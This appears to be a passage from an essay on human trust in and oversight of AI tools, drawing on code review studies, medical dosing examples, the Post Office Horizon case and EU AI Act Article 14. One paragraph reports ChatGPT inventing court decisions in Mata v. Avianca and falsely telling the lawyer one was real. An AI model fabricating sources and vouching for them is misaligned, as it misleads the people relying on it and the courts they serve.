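There is also some evidence that doctors don't simply copy AI output in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot used before patients saw a specialist. Specialists' notes from consultations with and without PreA showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. If specialists had adopted the chatbot's assessments wholesale, the notes would probably have differed. But the notes would also look alike if the specialists had ignored the chatbot, or if they had trusted it and its assessments matched what they would have concluded anyway.

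### Code review as AI output grows

Experiments last an hour or two, while an unquestioning attitude may take months to form. Software companies keep records of who reviewed each change to their code, so researchers can study how people check code over a longer period. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on, approve or reject before it becomes part of the product.

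He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling completed pull requests per engineer. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

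The proportion of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the proportion with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Judging by the records, human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed near 50%. A reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the code carefully, but the typical reviewer gave about twice as many of these silent approvals per month as before and no more reviews with comments.

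Another of the study's results counts against reading this as growing trust in AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely as the others to receive a human review, attracted about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion. So reviewers were not approving AI-written code more readily than other code. They had too much code of all kinds to review, and late in the period the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

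The fall in human review did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These crude measures of quality would miss faults that take months to appear and code that is hard to maintain. The company had also adopted AI with unusual enthusiasm, so its experience may not be typical.

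Figures from more organisations are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. However, the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people account for it. Among the contributors whom the study calls fleet operators, the review rate dropped below 30%, but these people already got less review than others in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, when their rate was about 50%.

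*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the existing code got their AI-assisted requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern reversed for work done without AI. Reviewers may have trusted the AI to make up for newcomers' inexperience, but newcomers might also use AI mainly for small, safe changes that need little review.

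### From behaviour to attitude

People can approve an AI's code unread, or follow its wrong reading of a mammogram, without having the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen calls trust. A reviewer with forty requests waiting may approve one without reading it and still worry about it afterwards. A radiologist may follow a wrong suggestion because she considered it and decided that the AI had seen something she missed.

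Spillner's reading times are better evidence about the attitude, because they show when people start to pay attention. Participants slowed down when the AI disagreed with them, so they were not dismissing every question about its suggestions. They may still have trusted it, since being contradicted is a fairly strong reason to think again even for someone who trusts the AI. It would be more informative to see how people respond to a weaker reason, such as a slightly unusual dose.

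An experiment could give the same slightly odd recommendations to two groups of clinicians, one that had used an accurate tool for weeks and one that was new to it. If the experienced users checked fewer of the odd recommendations, despite having plenty of time, that would be good evidence that their attitude had changed. The mammogram experiment was a small step in this direction because it began with ten correct suggestions, but every radiologist saw them, so it had no group of newcomers for comparison. Researchers could also ask participants to think aloud, as Rollwagen's did while wearing eye-tracking glasses, to find out whether someone who looked at an explanation was questioning the advice or just reading it.

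A company like the one He's team studied could test the effect of time pressure separately by halving its reviewers' workload for a month. If the reviewers went back to commenting on as many changes as before, they had probably stopped only because they were too busy. If they kept approving changes unread, and dismissed a colleague who asked whether the code was sound, they would have both dispositions that Nguyen's definition requires.

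## Why unquestioned machine outputs are dangerous when much depends on them

The software company that He's team studied saved its staff a lot of reading by reviewing less of its code, and on crude measures the code got no worse. Much unquestioned trust works out this well because a good tool is usually right. Nguyen, who is concerned with the times when the tool is wrong, describes the basic function of the unquestioning attitude as creating "efficiency by removing checks". Removing checks therefore creates both the benefit and the risk.

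A clinician who recalculates every dose a tool recommends has some chance of catching each mistake. If she stops checking, she saves time but loses that chance. A more accurate tool would make fewer mistakes, but it would not help her catch the rest. Nguyen compares this to a country opening its borders with a neighbour, which brings efficiency and freedom but also makes the country vulnerable.

### How errors spread between trusted parts

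Errors also travel further when nobody questions what they receive. Nguyen draws on Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied disasters in large organisations. In a loosely linked system, each unit questions and interprets what the previous one passes to it. In a tightly linked system, each unit acts directly on what it receives, like a program that uses a number from another program in its own calculations without checking it. Perrow thought tightly linked systems are very efficient but fail badly. He attributed the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to failures that cascaded unpredictably through a large, complex and tightly linked system.

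The elderly man whose weight someone had entered in pounds was at the end of such a chain. The error passed from his record to the dosing tool and then to Zoe, who signed the prescription. A pharmacist who questions the dose is a loose link and may stop the error. If she has also come to trust the tool, the hospital has become more tightly linked without buying new equipment, although its procedures still describe her as a safeguard.

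Perrow wrote about systems that are both complex and tightly linked. A short chain of trusted steps can also fail, but people can usually trace the fault afterwards. Tracing it is harder when the chain runs through several companies.

### Suppliers, modules and unseen changes

People who rely on a doctor also rely on everyone the doctor relied on. She may have read a journal article, whose authors depended on statisticians for their methods and on engineers for their instruments. Nguyen points out that we usually have no idea how far this reliance extends. He thinks the danger is greater when people stop questioning a complex technology, because they let it do part of their thinking, and its makers may pass that part on to others. Google Search, for example, guides its users' attention, and it contains modules from thousands of researchers and institutions, which use other modules in turn.

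A long chain is not a fault in itself, since the drug the clinician prescribes also reached her through many strangers, some of whom tested it. Nguyen's stronger point is that suppliers keep revising their modules, so something people trust can change without their knowing.

For example, a clinician might compare a tool's doses with her own for three months, find that they agree, and stop checking. A year later, the supplier changes how the tool estimates kidney function. Her evidence is about the old version, but the screen looks the same, so nothing prompts her to check again. A climber's rope also changes, but it wears gradually and the climber can inspect it.

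### Technological gullibility

Nguyen describes a newer kind of gullibility, which he calls "agential gullibility" in the Prindle Institute interview. People who are gullible in this way quickly and eagerly build any new technology into their thinking and activity, without considering how it might change them or make them vulnerable. Gullible people in the usual sense believe whatever anyone tells them.

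People can be gullible in this way without believing anything false. A fitness tracker may count steps accurately, but its owner may start to exercise for the sake of the count instead of her health. A hospital could have the same problem with a tool that recommends when to send patients home. If the tool is designed to keep stays short, staff who never question it may come to treat early discharge as the goal, even if all its predictions are accurate.

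Gullibility in this sense is a fault in how someone came to trust. A patient who trusts a well-tested system only because it is convenient is therefore gullible, while someone who investigates carefully and still chooses badly is only unlucky. This description doesn't fit many people who use AI at work, because they didn't choose the tool. When a hospital installs a tool and expects a clinician to use it, any gullibility is probably the hospital's.

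Nguyen calls the unquestioning attitude powerful and necessary, and says we should use it with great care. In his later paper *Hostile Epistemology*, he argues that perfect security is impossible for limited beings, who have to take shortcuts and trust one another to make sense of the world. In the interview *Trust, Expertise and Hostile Epistemology* (Brennan and Nguyen), he says that total distrust is impractical, while total trust invites corruption and domination by bad actors. His argument therefore explains what a hospital gives up when its staff stop checking doses, but not whether they should stop.

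### How a feeling of clarity ends inquiry

People sometimes stop checking before they have good reason to. Nguyen (2021) offers one explanation in *The Seductions of Clarity*. We can't investigate everything fully, so we need some signal that we have thought enough about a question for now. He suggests that we often use our feelings for this. Confusion prompts us to keep thinking, while a feeling of clarity prompts us to stop.

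Something can feel clear to people who don't understand it. When people understand something, they find it easier to classify its parts, see connections, generate explanations and tell others about it. A system of ideas that makes these things easy will tend to feel clear even if it is wrong. Manipulators can exploit this, and they have an advantage over honest explainers because they don't have to make their ideas accurate. Nguyen's main example is a conspiracy theory that seems to explain every event.

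The effect can also be unintended. Nguyen discusses institutional measures such as the Human Development Index, which reduces a country's quality of life to one score. In the interview with Brennan, he cites the historian Theodore Porter's explanation that numbers travel easily between institutions because people can understand them without knowing the context they came from.

A dose recommended by an AI tool is a number without its context, like Nguyen's examples in the paper, though those are not AI systems. "40 milligrams" looks the same on the screen whether the tool learned from thousands of similar patients or from three. A language model can add a well-organised paragraph of reasons, which may make the reader feel she understands the recommendation. Doctors who are unsure often hesitate or qualify what they tell a colleague. A model can present a wrong dose as fluently as a right one,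 so its user may get no such warning.

A lack of hesitation can mislead people about human experts too. Brennan and Nguyen discuss a study in which jurors tended to trust expert witnesses who made clear, confident and unqualified statements. Real experts were more likely to mention complications, and the more expertise a witness had, the less jurors tended to trust them.

A New York personal injury case, *Mata v. Avianca*, shows what can happen when professionals act on a fluent AI answer. A passenger's lawyer asked ChatGPT for earlier court decisions that would help his case, and it produced several that did not exist. To check whether one of them was real, he asked ChatGPT, the very source he should have been checking, and it answered that it was. The invented decisions went into a court filing, the airline's lawyers could not find them, and in June 2023 the judge fined the passenger's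 lawyers and their firm $5,000. The airline's lawyers had every reason to look the decisions up, but most patients have no opposing party to check the output of their doctor's software.

Nguyen says that his evidence can make his explanation only a plausible hypothesis, and that the feeling of clarity is one signal among others. In *The dark side of clarity*, Nie (2024) develops a related idea, arguing that when something seems clear to a person, the experience can sometimes compel them to believe it.

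J. D. Trout, another philosopher, thinks scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge an explanation by whether it makes good predictions. Nguyen replies that this may suit long scientific projects but not people who must decide quickly with limited resources.

### When other people bear the cost

Someone who trusts a fitness tracker too readily mostly harms herself. But when a clinician stops questioning a dosing tool, she or her hospital saves time, while the patient risks getting the wrong dose. The patient didn't choose to trust the tool and may not know it exists. This split between who benefits and who is at risk is one reason why consequential outputs need separate treatment.

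A trusted tool can also repeat one error many times. If twenty doctors work out doses for themselves, they will make different mistakes, and a colleague may notice some of them. If all twenty trust a tool that handles kidney disease badly, they will make the same mistake with the same kind of patient, and a second opinion from any of them will probably confirm it. Nguyen gives a harmless example in the Prindle Institute interview. He says there used to be a huge variety of recipes for cassoulet, and he worries that most people now search Google and cook one of the first that appear. He thinks it is new for so many people to build a single outside source into their thinking.

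An invented example shows how much checking can matter. Suppose two hospitals use the same tool, and at each one it makes 10,000 recommendations, 300 of them wrong. Reviewers at the first hospital question every recommendation and catch 60% of the errors, leaving 120. Reviewers at the second trust the tool and catch only 5%, leaving 285. Both hospitals can truthfully say that their tool is 97% accurate and that a person reviews every output, but the second lets through 165 more errors.

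If questioning a recommendation takes two minutes, the first hospital spends about 333 hours on the 10,000 cases, or roughly two hours for each extra error it stops. Two hours is very little time to spend preventing a fatal overdose, though it would be far too long for a bad film recommendation. To judge whether the checking is worthwhile, the hospital therefore needs to know how the errors affect people as well as how accurate the tool is.

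An evaluation of an AI tool should also check which people its errors affect. Suppose a tool is wrong for 300 of 10,000 patients, and 200 of those 300 are among the 500 who have kidney disease. The tool is then wrong for 40% of patients with kidney disease and about 1% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is still 97%, but that figure is of little use to someone with kidney disease.

### The Post Office Horizon case

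One of the worst known cases of people accepting a computer's output involved Horizon, the software that the British Post Office used for its branch accounts. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing from local branches, which are run by subpostmasters. More than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In the 11 years before 1999 there had been 90 convictions, most of them after Horizon came into use in 1996. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports that many subpostmasters went to prison.

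English law had once been more demanding about evidence from computers. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer-produced statement out of court unless the party using it could show two things:

- There were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate.
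- The computer had been operating properly at the relevant times, or any fault had not affected the statement's accuracy.

The Post Office wanted this rule removed. The Law Gazette describes a concern that prosecutions could fail simply because the evidence did not meet the rule's technical requirements. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. Parliament did so in 1999, and from 2000 the courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence that it had not. In her foreword to the ministry's document, the justice minister Sarah Sackman summarised the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

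The presumption is rebuttable. If a defendant can show that the software may not have been working properly, whoever relies on its evidence has to prove that it was. The presumption resembles the attitude Nguyen describes in that a court accepts the output until it has a reason to question it. But subpostmasters had great difficulty providing such a reason. DIGIT reports that the government attributed the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence properly, which kept subpostmasters from challenging Horizon effectively. Being allowed to rebut the presumption gives defendants little protection if their opponent holds the evidence they need.

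Each court was also in a poor position to see the pattern, because the judge or jury saw only one defendant and one set of accounts. The reported figures amount to more than 50 convictions a year after 1999, compared with about eight a year before. Someone looking at all the cases together should have asked why so many subpostmasters had apparently become thieves.

Parliament eventually quashed the convictions through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which became law on 24 May 2024. Disputes continued over Capture, software that branches had used before Horizon. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reported in June that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that convictions based on Capture were unsafe.

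### Where reform of the presumption stands

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked lawyers, software experts and others whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. Sackman warned, in a statement quoted in the Morning Star's *Government to review use of digital evidence in courts*, that "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence could devastate people's lives. The ministry wanted any reform to cover software-generated evidence, including the output of AI and algorithms. It proposed to exclude material that a device only records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

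The consultation closed on 15 April 2025. In September 2026, the ministry was still promising a summary of the responses "in due course" on its page, which announced no change to the law. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform after the first volume of the Horizon inquiry's final report appeared. It also cited revelations that people in the courts service had covered up a software bug that lost or overwrote evidence, or made it appear lost.

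Reform would not be simple. The ministry noted that computer evidence is now common in fraud and sexual offence cases, and in driving offences, which courts handle in large numbers. If prosecutors had to prove that every computer worked, many sound cases could slow down or fail. According to DIGIT, the government also said that changing the presumption could not protect against people who mislead a court about the accuracy of their evidence.

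### What Horizon shows about trusting machines

Horizon was not AI, so the case is not evidence of how often AI systems make mistakes. It also doesn't show that the judges and jurors had an unquestioning attitude. Some may have doubted the accounts but thought that the law and the evidence before them left little choice. Anyone at the Post Office who knew about the faults and concealed them was not trusting Horizon, so teaching people to question computers more would not have prevented the concealment.

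The case does show that an institution can accept a machine's outputs by default, whatever the people in it privately think, and that distrusting a system doesn't protect someone when other people act on its output. A subpostmaster who knew she had taken nothing had an excellent reason to doubt Horizon, but her doubts could help her only if a court had the means to take them seriously.

AI could make such doubts harder to raise. Prosecutors in England and Wales must look for material that might undermine their case or help the defence, often among millions of digital records. In January 2026, the government gave an update on its response to an independent review of disclosure and fraud offences and committed to modernising this process. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box*, published in September 2026, considers what could happen when AI helps sort the records.

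It describes a hypothetical fraud investigation with five million documents. A system looking for evidence that people knew about the fraud might find every message containing "scheme" or "fake", but miss an ordinary-looking email that supports the defence. Prosecutors can choose the system and write its instructions, but private companies decide how to train it and how it ranks documents, and may keep those decisions secret. This is the repeated outsourcing that Nguyen describes, in a case where someone could go to prison. The example illustrates a risk and doesn't describe an actual wrongful conviction. In one way, the defendant would be worse off than the subpostmasters, who could at least see the figures that Horizon produced and dispute them. He can't dispute a system's decision about an email if nobody tells him the email exists.

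### Whether human judgement would be worse

People sometimes make more mistakes than machines do. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* warns that unwarranted distrust can do serious harm, for instance when someone gives up an accurate diagnostic tool. In Chanda's study, always accepting the system's answer would have led to fewer mistakes than physicians made when they checked its sources. In the invented example, if clinicians working alone would get 500 of the 10,000 doses wrong, even the hospital that trusts its tool does better, with 285 errors.

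This is a good argument for using the tool, but it doesn't yet show that clinicians should stop questioning it. The fair comparison is with the first hospital, where clinicians question the same tool and let through only 120 errors.

The example has so far assumed that questioning does no harm, but reviewers who question everything will sometimes replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one. If they did this to 1% of the 9,700 correct recommendations, they would add 97 errors, for a total of 217, which is still fewer than the 285 errors from trusting the tool. At 2% they would add 194, for a total of 314, which is more than if they had trusted it. With these numbers, questioning stops being worthwhile once reviewers wrongly change more than about 1.7% of the correct recommendations. More questioning can therefore lead to more errors, so a hospital has to find out how well its reviewers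 can tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

A machine repeats its errors. Human errors can be more varied, but a prejudice that many doctors share will also harm the same patients again and again. Such a pattern might be easier to find in a machine, because a hospital can test the machine on thousands of records. But staff who have stopped asking whether the tool works are unlikely to ask for such a test.

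The objection is weakest when people use a machine's average record to settle a dispute about a particular case. A tool that is right more often than people are may deserve to be the normal basis for decisions, but it will still be wrong about some people, and they need a way to have their cases reopened. Even if Horizon had been right about every other branch, that would not have helped a subpostmaster accused of stealing because of a software fault.

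## When to stop questioning and when to start again

Someone who has stopped questioning a tool can still be ready to question it again. The philosopher Rico Hauswald defends this combination in *Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware", 2023). He agrees with Hatherley and Ryan that some forms of trust require feelings, motives or a moral standing that current AI systems lack. But he thinks "trust" covers several attitudes, and that people can have one of them, Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, toward an AI system.

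Hauswald also disagrees with the view that everyone can and should trust AI once engineers have made it trustworthy. He rejects blind trust in any system, however well designed, because the judgement that it is trustworthy can always be wrong. He wants trust to come with enough epistemic vigilance, which he describes as a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude, perhaps only for a while, when signs of malfunction or unreliability appear. This vigilance doesn't include looking for such signs, because he thinks someone actively looking for them is not trusting.

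Nguyen says that a strong enough reason can overturn trust, and Hauswald adds that people ought to be sensitive to certain reasons. A clinician who would question her dosing tool only after a patient collapsed might trust it in Nguyen's sense, but by Hauswald's standard her trust would be blind.

### Monitoring without searching

Hauswald takes the idea of epistemic vigilance from a 2010 paper by Dan Sperber and six colleagues, who argued that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. These mechanisms respond to speakers who seem dishonest or incompetent, and to claims that fit badly with what the hearer already believes. Sperber and his colleagues compared vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust strangers not to walk into them, but they still track where everyone is heading, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention to anyone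 who looks distracted or aggressive.

Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, explains why this kind of monitoring can be compatible with trust. Like Keren, he thinks that people who install cameras to watch someone don't trust her. But parents can trust a friend to look after their children even as they unconsciously monitor her for signs of ill will or incompetence. They start checking deliberately only if this monitoring picks up such signs.

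Levy asks whether people should try to be more vigilant after someone has deceived them. In one example, three authors sent 20 hoax papers to journals in fields such as gender studies, and the journals had accepted seven by the time the project ended. In the other, a neuroscientist invented an anthropology professor on Twitter and later announced that the professor had died of COVID-19. A geneticist who had been taken in said, "we should have known". Looking back, people saw warning signs, such as the stock photos on the professor's account and the times the neuroscientist had answered questions addressed to the professor.

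Levy disagrees, because each sign had an innocent explanation. A real professor who feared her university's reaction might well have used stock photos to hide her identity. He argues that evidence about sincerity is so ambiguous that someone looking for deception will find signs of it everywhere, and that trying to trust slightly less tends to end in distrust. Since honest people far outnumber frauds, a more suspicious reader would probably reject more honest people than frauds. Levy doubts that people can avoid this by adjusting only their implicit monitoring. A reviewer who read about retracted papers every day would soon be looking for fraud in every submission.

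This argument is weaker for tools than for people. Levy isn't writing about trust in machines, since he thinks a car that won't start can disappoint its owner but not betray her. A clinician can compare a suspicious dose with a printed table, which will usually resolve more doubt than rereading a stranger's tweets. She can also check every dose for newborns without starting to suspect the doses for adults. But experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that some people lose confidence in a whole system after seeing it make one mistake.

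Another part of Levy's account is more worrying when applied to machines. He thinks feedback keeps implicit vigilance at about the right level, so people become more alert as fraud becomes more common. Most of us have learned to ignore emails from Nigerian princes because we have heard what happens to those who reply. But a clinician who prescribes slightly too much of a drug may never find out, because patients get worse for many reasons, so her vigilance could remain too low for years.

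### Errors that look like correct answers

Hauswald's kind of vigilance also depends on there being signs of error, and a fluent AI system may not hesitate the way an unsure doctor would. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adds that people may dismiss their own doubts too quickly because they assume a system with a good record has already taken those doubts into account.

Designers could try to make AI systems sound more hesitant. *Vertrauen in Chatbots*, a German-language thesis from the University of Vienna, compared tentatively worded chatbot answers with more definite ones. People trusted the tentative chatbots less, but the wording had no significant effect on whether they checked the original text for errors or simply adopted the chatbot's answer. This suggests that tentative wording can lower people's reported trust without getting them to check more, though one thesis can't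 show that it never helps.

A warning about the source may work better. *Beware of vested interests* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements about a fictitious town. The conclusion came from either a highly regarded member of the community or a corrupt local politician. Suspicion of the politician made people better at recognising unjustified conclusions, and they recognised justified ones about equally well whichever source had drawn them.

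However, these participants had all the information they needed, since anyone can test a short argument by thinking about it. Zoe, the clinician whose tool had the wrong weight for her patient, could not have found the mistake by thinking harder about the dose.

Whether a user can notice an error without looking for it depends on the error and on what she knows. If a dose is wrong for one patient but normal for others, making her more sensitive to signs of error won't help her notice it.

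Someone else can sometimes supply the sign. A hospital's software could compare each new weight with the one from the last visit and show a warning if it had doubled. Zoe would then have a reason to suspend her trust without looking for one. But the warning would help only with kinds of error that someone had anticipated, and she might start dismissing warnings if too many were false.

### Lange's reasons to reopen the question

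Lange gives a more definite account of what should make people stop deferring to an AI system. He starts with a view he calls AI preemptionism, on which the output of a system reliably better than its user should replace the user's own reasons, not just add to them. The main argument for AI preemptionism is the system's track record, and the view is close to Keren's account of what people do when they take someone's word.

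An example shows the strength of that argument. Suppose a system is right about whether a scan shows a tumour 95% of the time, a doctor is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 23% of the scans, and the system will be right in about 83% of those disagreements. If the doctor has no other information, she does best to always accept the system's answer.

Lange rejects preemptionism because even a very accurate system may overlook something its user knows. He proposes that people should normally defer to a system with a well-established advantage over them, but should withhold or reconsider this deference in any of four situations:

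- The question falls outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human expert or another AI system of comparable reliability disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the system may plausibly not have considered.

The user's own disagreement is not on the list, and the scan example shows why it shouldn't be. But if a second system that was also right 95% of the time disagreed with the first, each would be equally likely to be right, and the doctor would have good reason to look again. She would also have good reason to look again if she knew that the patient had a metal implant and the system had seen only the scan.

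These conditions are more useful than a general instruction to be careful. Zoe could apply them while still trusting her tool, since she would only need to react when the relevant information reached her. But Lange also wants deference to be active and reflective, with users continuously assessing the system's reliability. A clinician who assessed the tool at each dose would not have an unquestioning attitude, but she could have one if the hospital assessed it and told her when its reliability had changed.

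Lange thinks his account would help experts keep their skills, because they must stay able to recognise these situations. That gives them a reason to keep their skills but not much practice. If the tool is wrong about one patient in a hundred, a clinician who steps in only for that patient will rarely work out a difficult dose herself. A hospital might have to give her some cases to do without the tool.

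Lange accepts that few current systems would meet his requirements for default deference. He thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close, if they have been through rigorous clinical validation and give clinicians a way to question odd results.

### Distrusting how people use a system

An output can be accurate and still give someone reason to be wary. In an example from *Healthy Distrust in AI systems*, a health insurer uses a system to estimate people's risk of future illness, and uses the estimates to raise their premiums or refuse them cover. Independent agencies may have certified the system, but a customer could reasonably distrust it because the insurer would make money by overestimating risks, even if it has never done so.

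The paper defines healthy distrust as a justified stance of caution or opposition, partly rational and partly emotional, toward a particular use of AI in a particular social setting. Because the distrust is directed at that use rather than at the software, the customer might not object to her doctor using the same system to decide which screening tests to offer her.

This is different from doubting the system's accuracy. The paper discusses the psychologist Ruth Mayo's proposal that people pause to ask whether information is accurate before accepting or rejecting it. Her advice is useful against misinformation, at least for people who know enough to judge. It would not help the insurer's customer much, because an accurate estimate may be what lets the insurer refuse her. In Nguyen's terms, she could accept the estimate without question and still distrust what the insurer will do with it.

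The paper also borrows a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People take a risk when harm could result from their own decision, and face a danger when it could come from elsewhere. The insurer takes a risk by adopting the system, while its customers face a danger. Luhmann linked trust only to risk, so on his view it makes little sense to ask the customers to trust the system. The same is true of a patient whose doctor uses a dosing tool the patient has never heard of.

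Including emotion in the definition makes it harder to say when distrust is healthy. The insurer example is convincing because the customer can point to a financial motive, and a vague dislike of new technology would be much less convincing. The paper answers that distrust always depends on trusting something else, and that we should judge the distrust by what we are trusting. For example, a doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis may be relying on her long experience with the disease.

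Many people lack such experience, and others can't act on their distrust because their employer or a welfare office requires them to use the system. The paper acknowledges both problems and concedes that healthy distrust could delay useful systems. It argues that the delay is worthwhile for many current uses of AI because people need time to learn about a proposed use and decide whether they want it.

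### When a check is worth its cost

Vigilance and healthy distrust don't tell a hospital how many of a tool's outputs its staff should check. A simple rule can help, though all the figures here are invented. Someone should check an output if

**probability of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss from the error > cost of the check.**

Suppose that 2% of outputs are wrong, a check catches 60% of the errors, and each check costs £20 in staff time. If an error would cost £5,000, a check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × £5,000 = £60, so it is worth making. If an error would cost only £500, a check prevents an average loss of £6, so it isn't. A check breaks even when an error would cost about £1,670. High stakes can justify a check even when an error is unlikely, just as they can for people who double-check what they already believe.

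The chance of catching an error matters as much as the stakes. In the £5,000 case, if a reviewer trusts the tool and catches only 5% of its errors, each check costs £20 but prevents an average loss of only £5. The rule also leaves out the harm that checking can do. If a reviewer catches 60% of errors but wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs, and each of these mistakes also costs £5,000, she causes an average loss of £49 per check. The net benefit of each check falls from £60 to £11, which is less than the £20 it costs.

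The loss has to include harm to patients as well as the hospital's legal bills. The hospital may also refuse to put a price on some harms and instead require a check of every chemotherapy dose.

A clinician could not apply this rule to every output and also trust the tool. To apply it to a particular dose, she has to ask how likely that dose is to be wrong. Even if she decides the dose isn't worth checking, she has already reopened the question, like Holton's smoker at the party. The calculations would also use up much of the attention that trust is supposed to save.

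The rule is more useful for deciding in advance which kinds of output to check. In the earlier example, the tool was wrong for 40% of patients with kidney disease and about 1% of everyone else. Even if an error costs only £500, a check prevents an average loss of £120 for a patient with kidney disease and about £3 for anyone else. The hospital could tell its clinicians to check every dose for patients with kidney disease and stop questioning the others. Clinicians could follow that one instruction without thinking about probabilities while prescribing.

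The same reasoning can suggest when to stop checking. If an error would cost £5,000 and a check costs £20, checking pays for itself only if it catches at least one error per 250 outputs on average. If checks did catch errors that often, 750 in a row would find nothing only about 5% of the time, so such a run is fairly good evidence that checking no longer pays. If an error would cost £500, about 75 checks would be enough. How much evidence people need before they stop questioning a tool therefore depends on the stakes as well as on the tool.

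If reviewers catch no errors for a long time, it could also mean that they are missing them, in which case the hospital needs better checks rather than fewer. It can test this by adding known errors to the outputs and removing any that reviewers miss before they reach a patient. Airports test security staff similarly by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. The hospital should also restart the count whenever the supplier changes the tool.

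### Checks by other people

A person can trust a tool more safely if other people are questioning it. Levy thinks academia copes with fraud in this way. The hoax papers came to light because a journal and several reporters tried to confirm who had written one of them, not because every reader became suspicious. He concludes that people should trust one another and also trust their networks to filter out most deception.

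AI may weaken such networks. Koskinen (2023) describes the idea that scientists manage their dependence on one another through trust between responsible people, under the control of institutions. She argues that AI applications don't fit this arrangement, because they are not responsible agents and scientists may never be able to see how they work. In her view, scientists can only rely on these applications, not trust them, and they do so blindly. An institution can reduce this blindness by testing a system's outputs, as Durán recommends, but only if particular people are responsible for the tests.

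Designers often look for trustworthiness in a system's transparency and reliability. Magnus asks whether these solve the problem from the user's point of view. They solve little for a patient who can't assess either one. The patient has to depend on someone who can, and so has an interest in knowing whether anyone is checking, and how.

Narayanan and Tan's suggestion that one party should trust while another deliberates can take several forms, which protect people in different ways. One is for staff to check a random sample of a tool's outputs. Checking 500 of 10,000 outputs at £20 each would cost £10,000 instead of £200,000. If 2% of outputs were wrong and staff caught 60% of the errors they checked, they would find about six of the 200 errors. This would do almost nothing to protect individual patients. But if the error rate rose to 6%, staff would find about 18 errors, and the hospital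 would know that something had changed. Sampling is therefore a good way to alert clinicians when they should start questioning again.

A second reader who examines every output can protect individual patients if she works independently. Two readers who each catch 60% of errors will together miss only 16% if their misses are unrelated. If the second reader sees the first one's approval and accepts it, they will miss 40%, the same as one reader alone, and the hospital will be paying for a second reader who adds no protection.

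Audits find patterns, but usually too late to help the patients already affected, as in Zoe's case. They therefore work best alongside checks on the outputs that could do the most harm. Auditors can also exercise healthy distrust by asking whether the tool serves the patients' interests or the seller's, which an accuracy test would not show.

### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many used in medicine, employment and law enforcement, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

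The duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's report *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 14 is mainly about what overseers are able to do, so a provider could meet its design requirements and the overseer could still approve everything. Like Esi with her own memories, an overseer could understand automation bias and still accept each output. The physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice even though they had been trained to evaluate AI output.

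The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. Requiring separate checks means the second person can't just accept what the first one decided.

### When oversight hides trust

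A human overseer can make unquestioned trust harder to see. If a hospital announced that its tool chose doses automatically, patients and regulators would probably ask how the hospital had tested it. They may not ask if the hospital's records show that a clinician approved every dose, even if she has never rejected one, because they trust her to question the tool. If a patient is harmed, the hospital can also blame her for a decision she had no time to examine.

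This is a good objection to treating signatures as proof of oversight, but not to oversight itself. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* suggests that overseers must at least anticipate that a system can fail, and so need some distrust of it. A hospital can test whether its overseers are distrustful enough by planting errors and counting how many they catch. The number of outputs they reject is a much weaker measure, since a clinician who rejects nothing may be inattentive or may have an excellent tool. The hospital should also find out whether its overseers have enough time to examine an output and enough authority to reject it.

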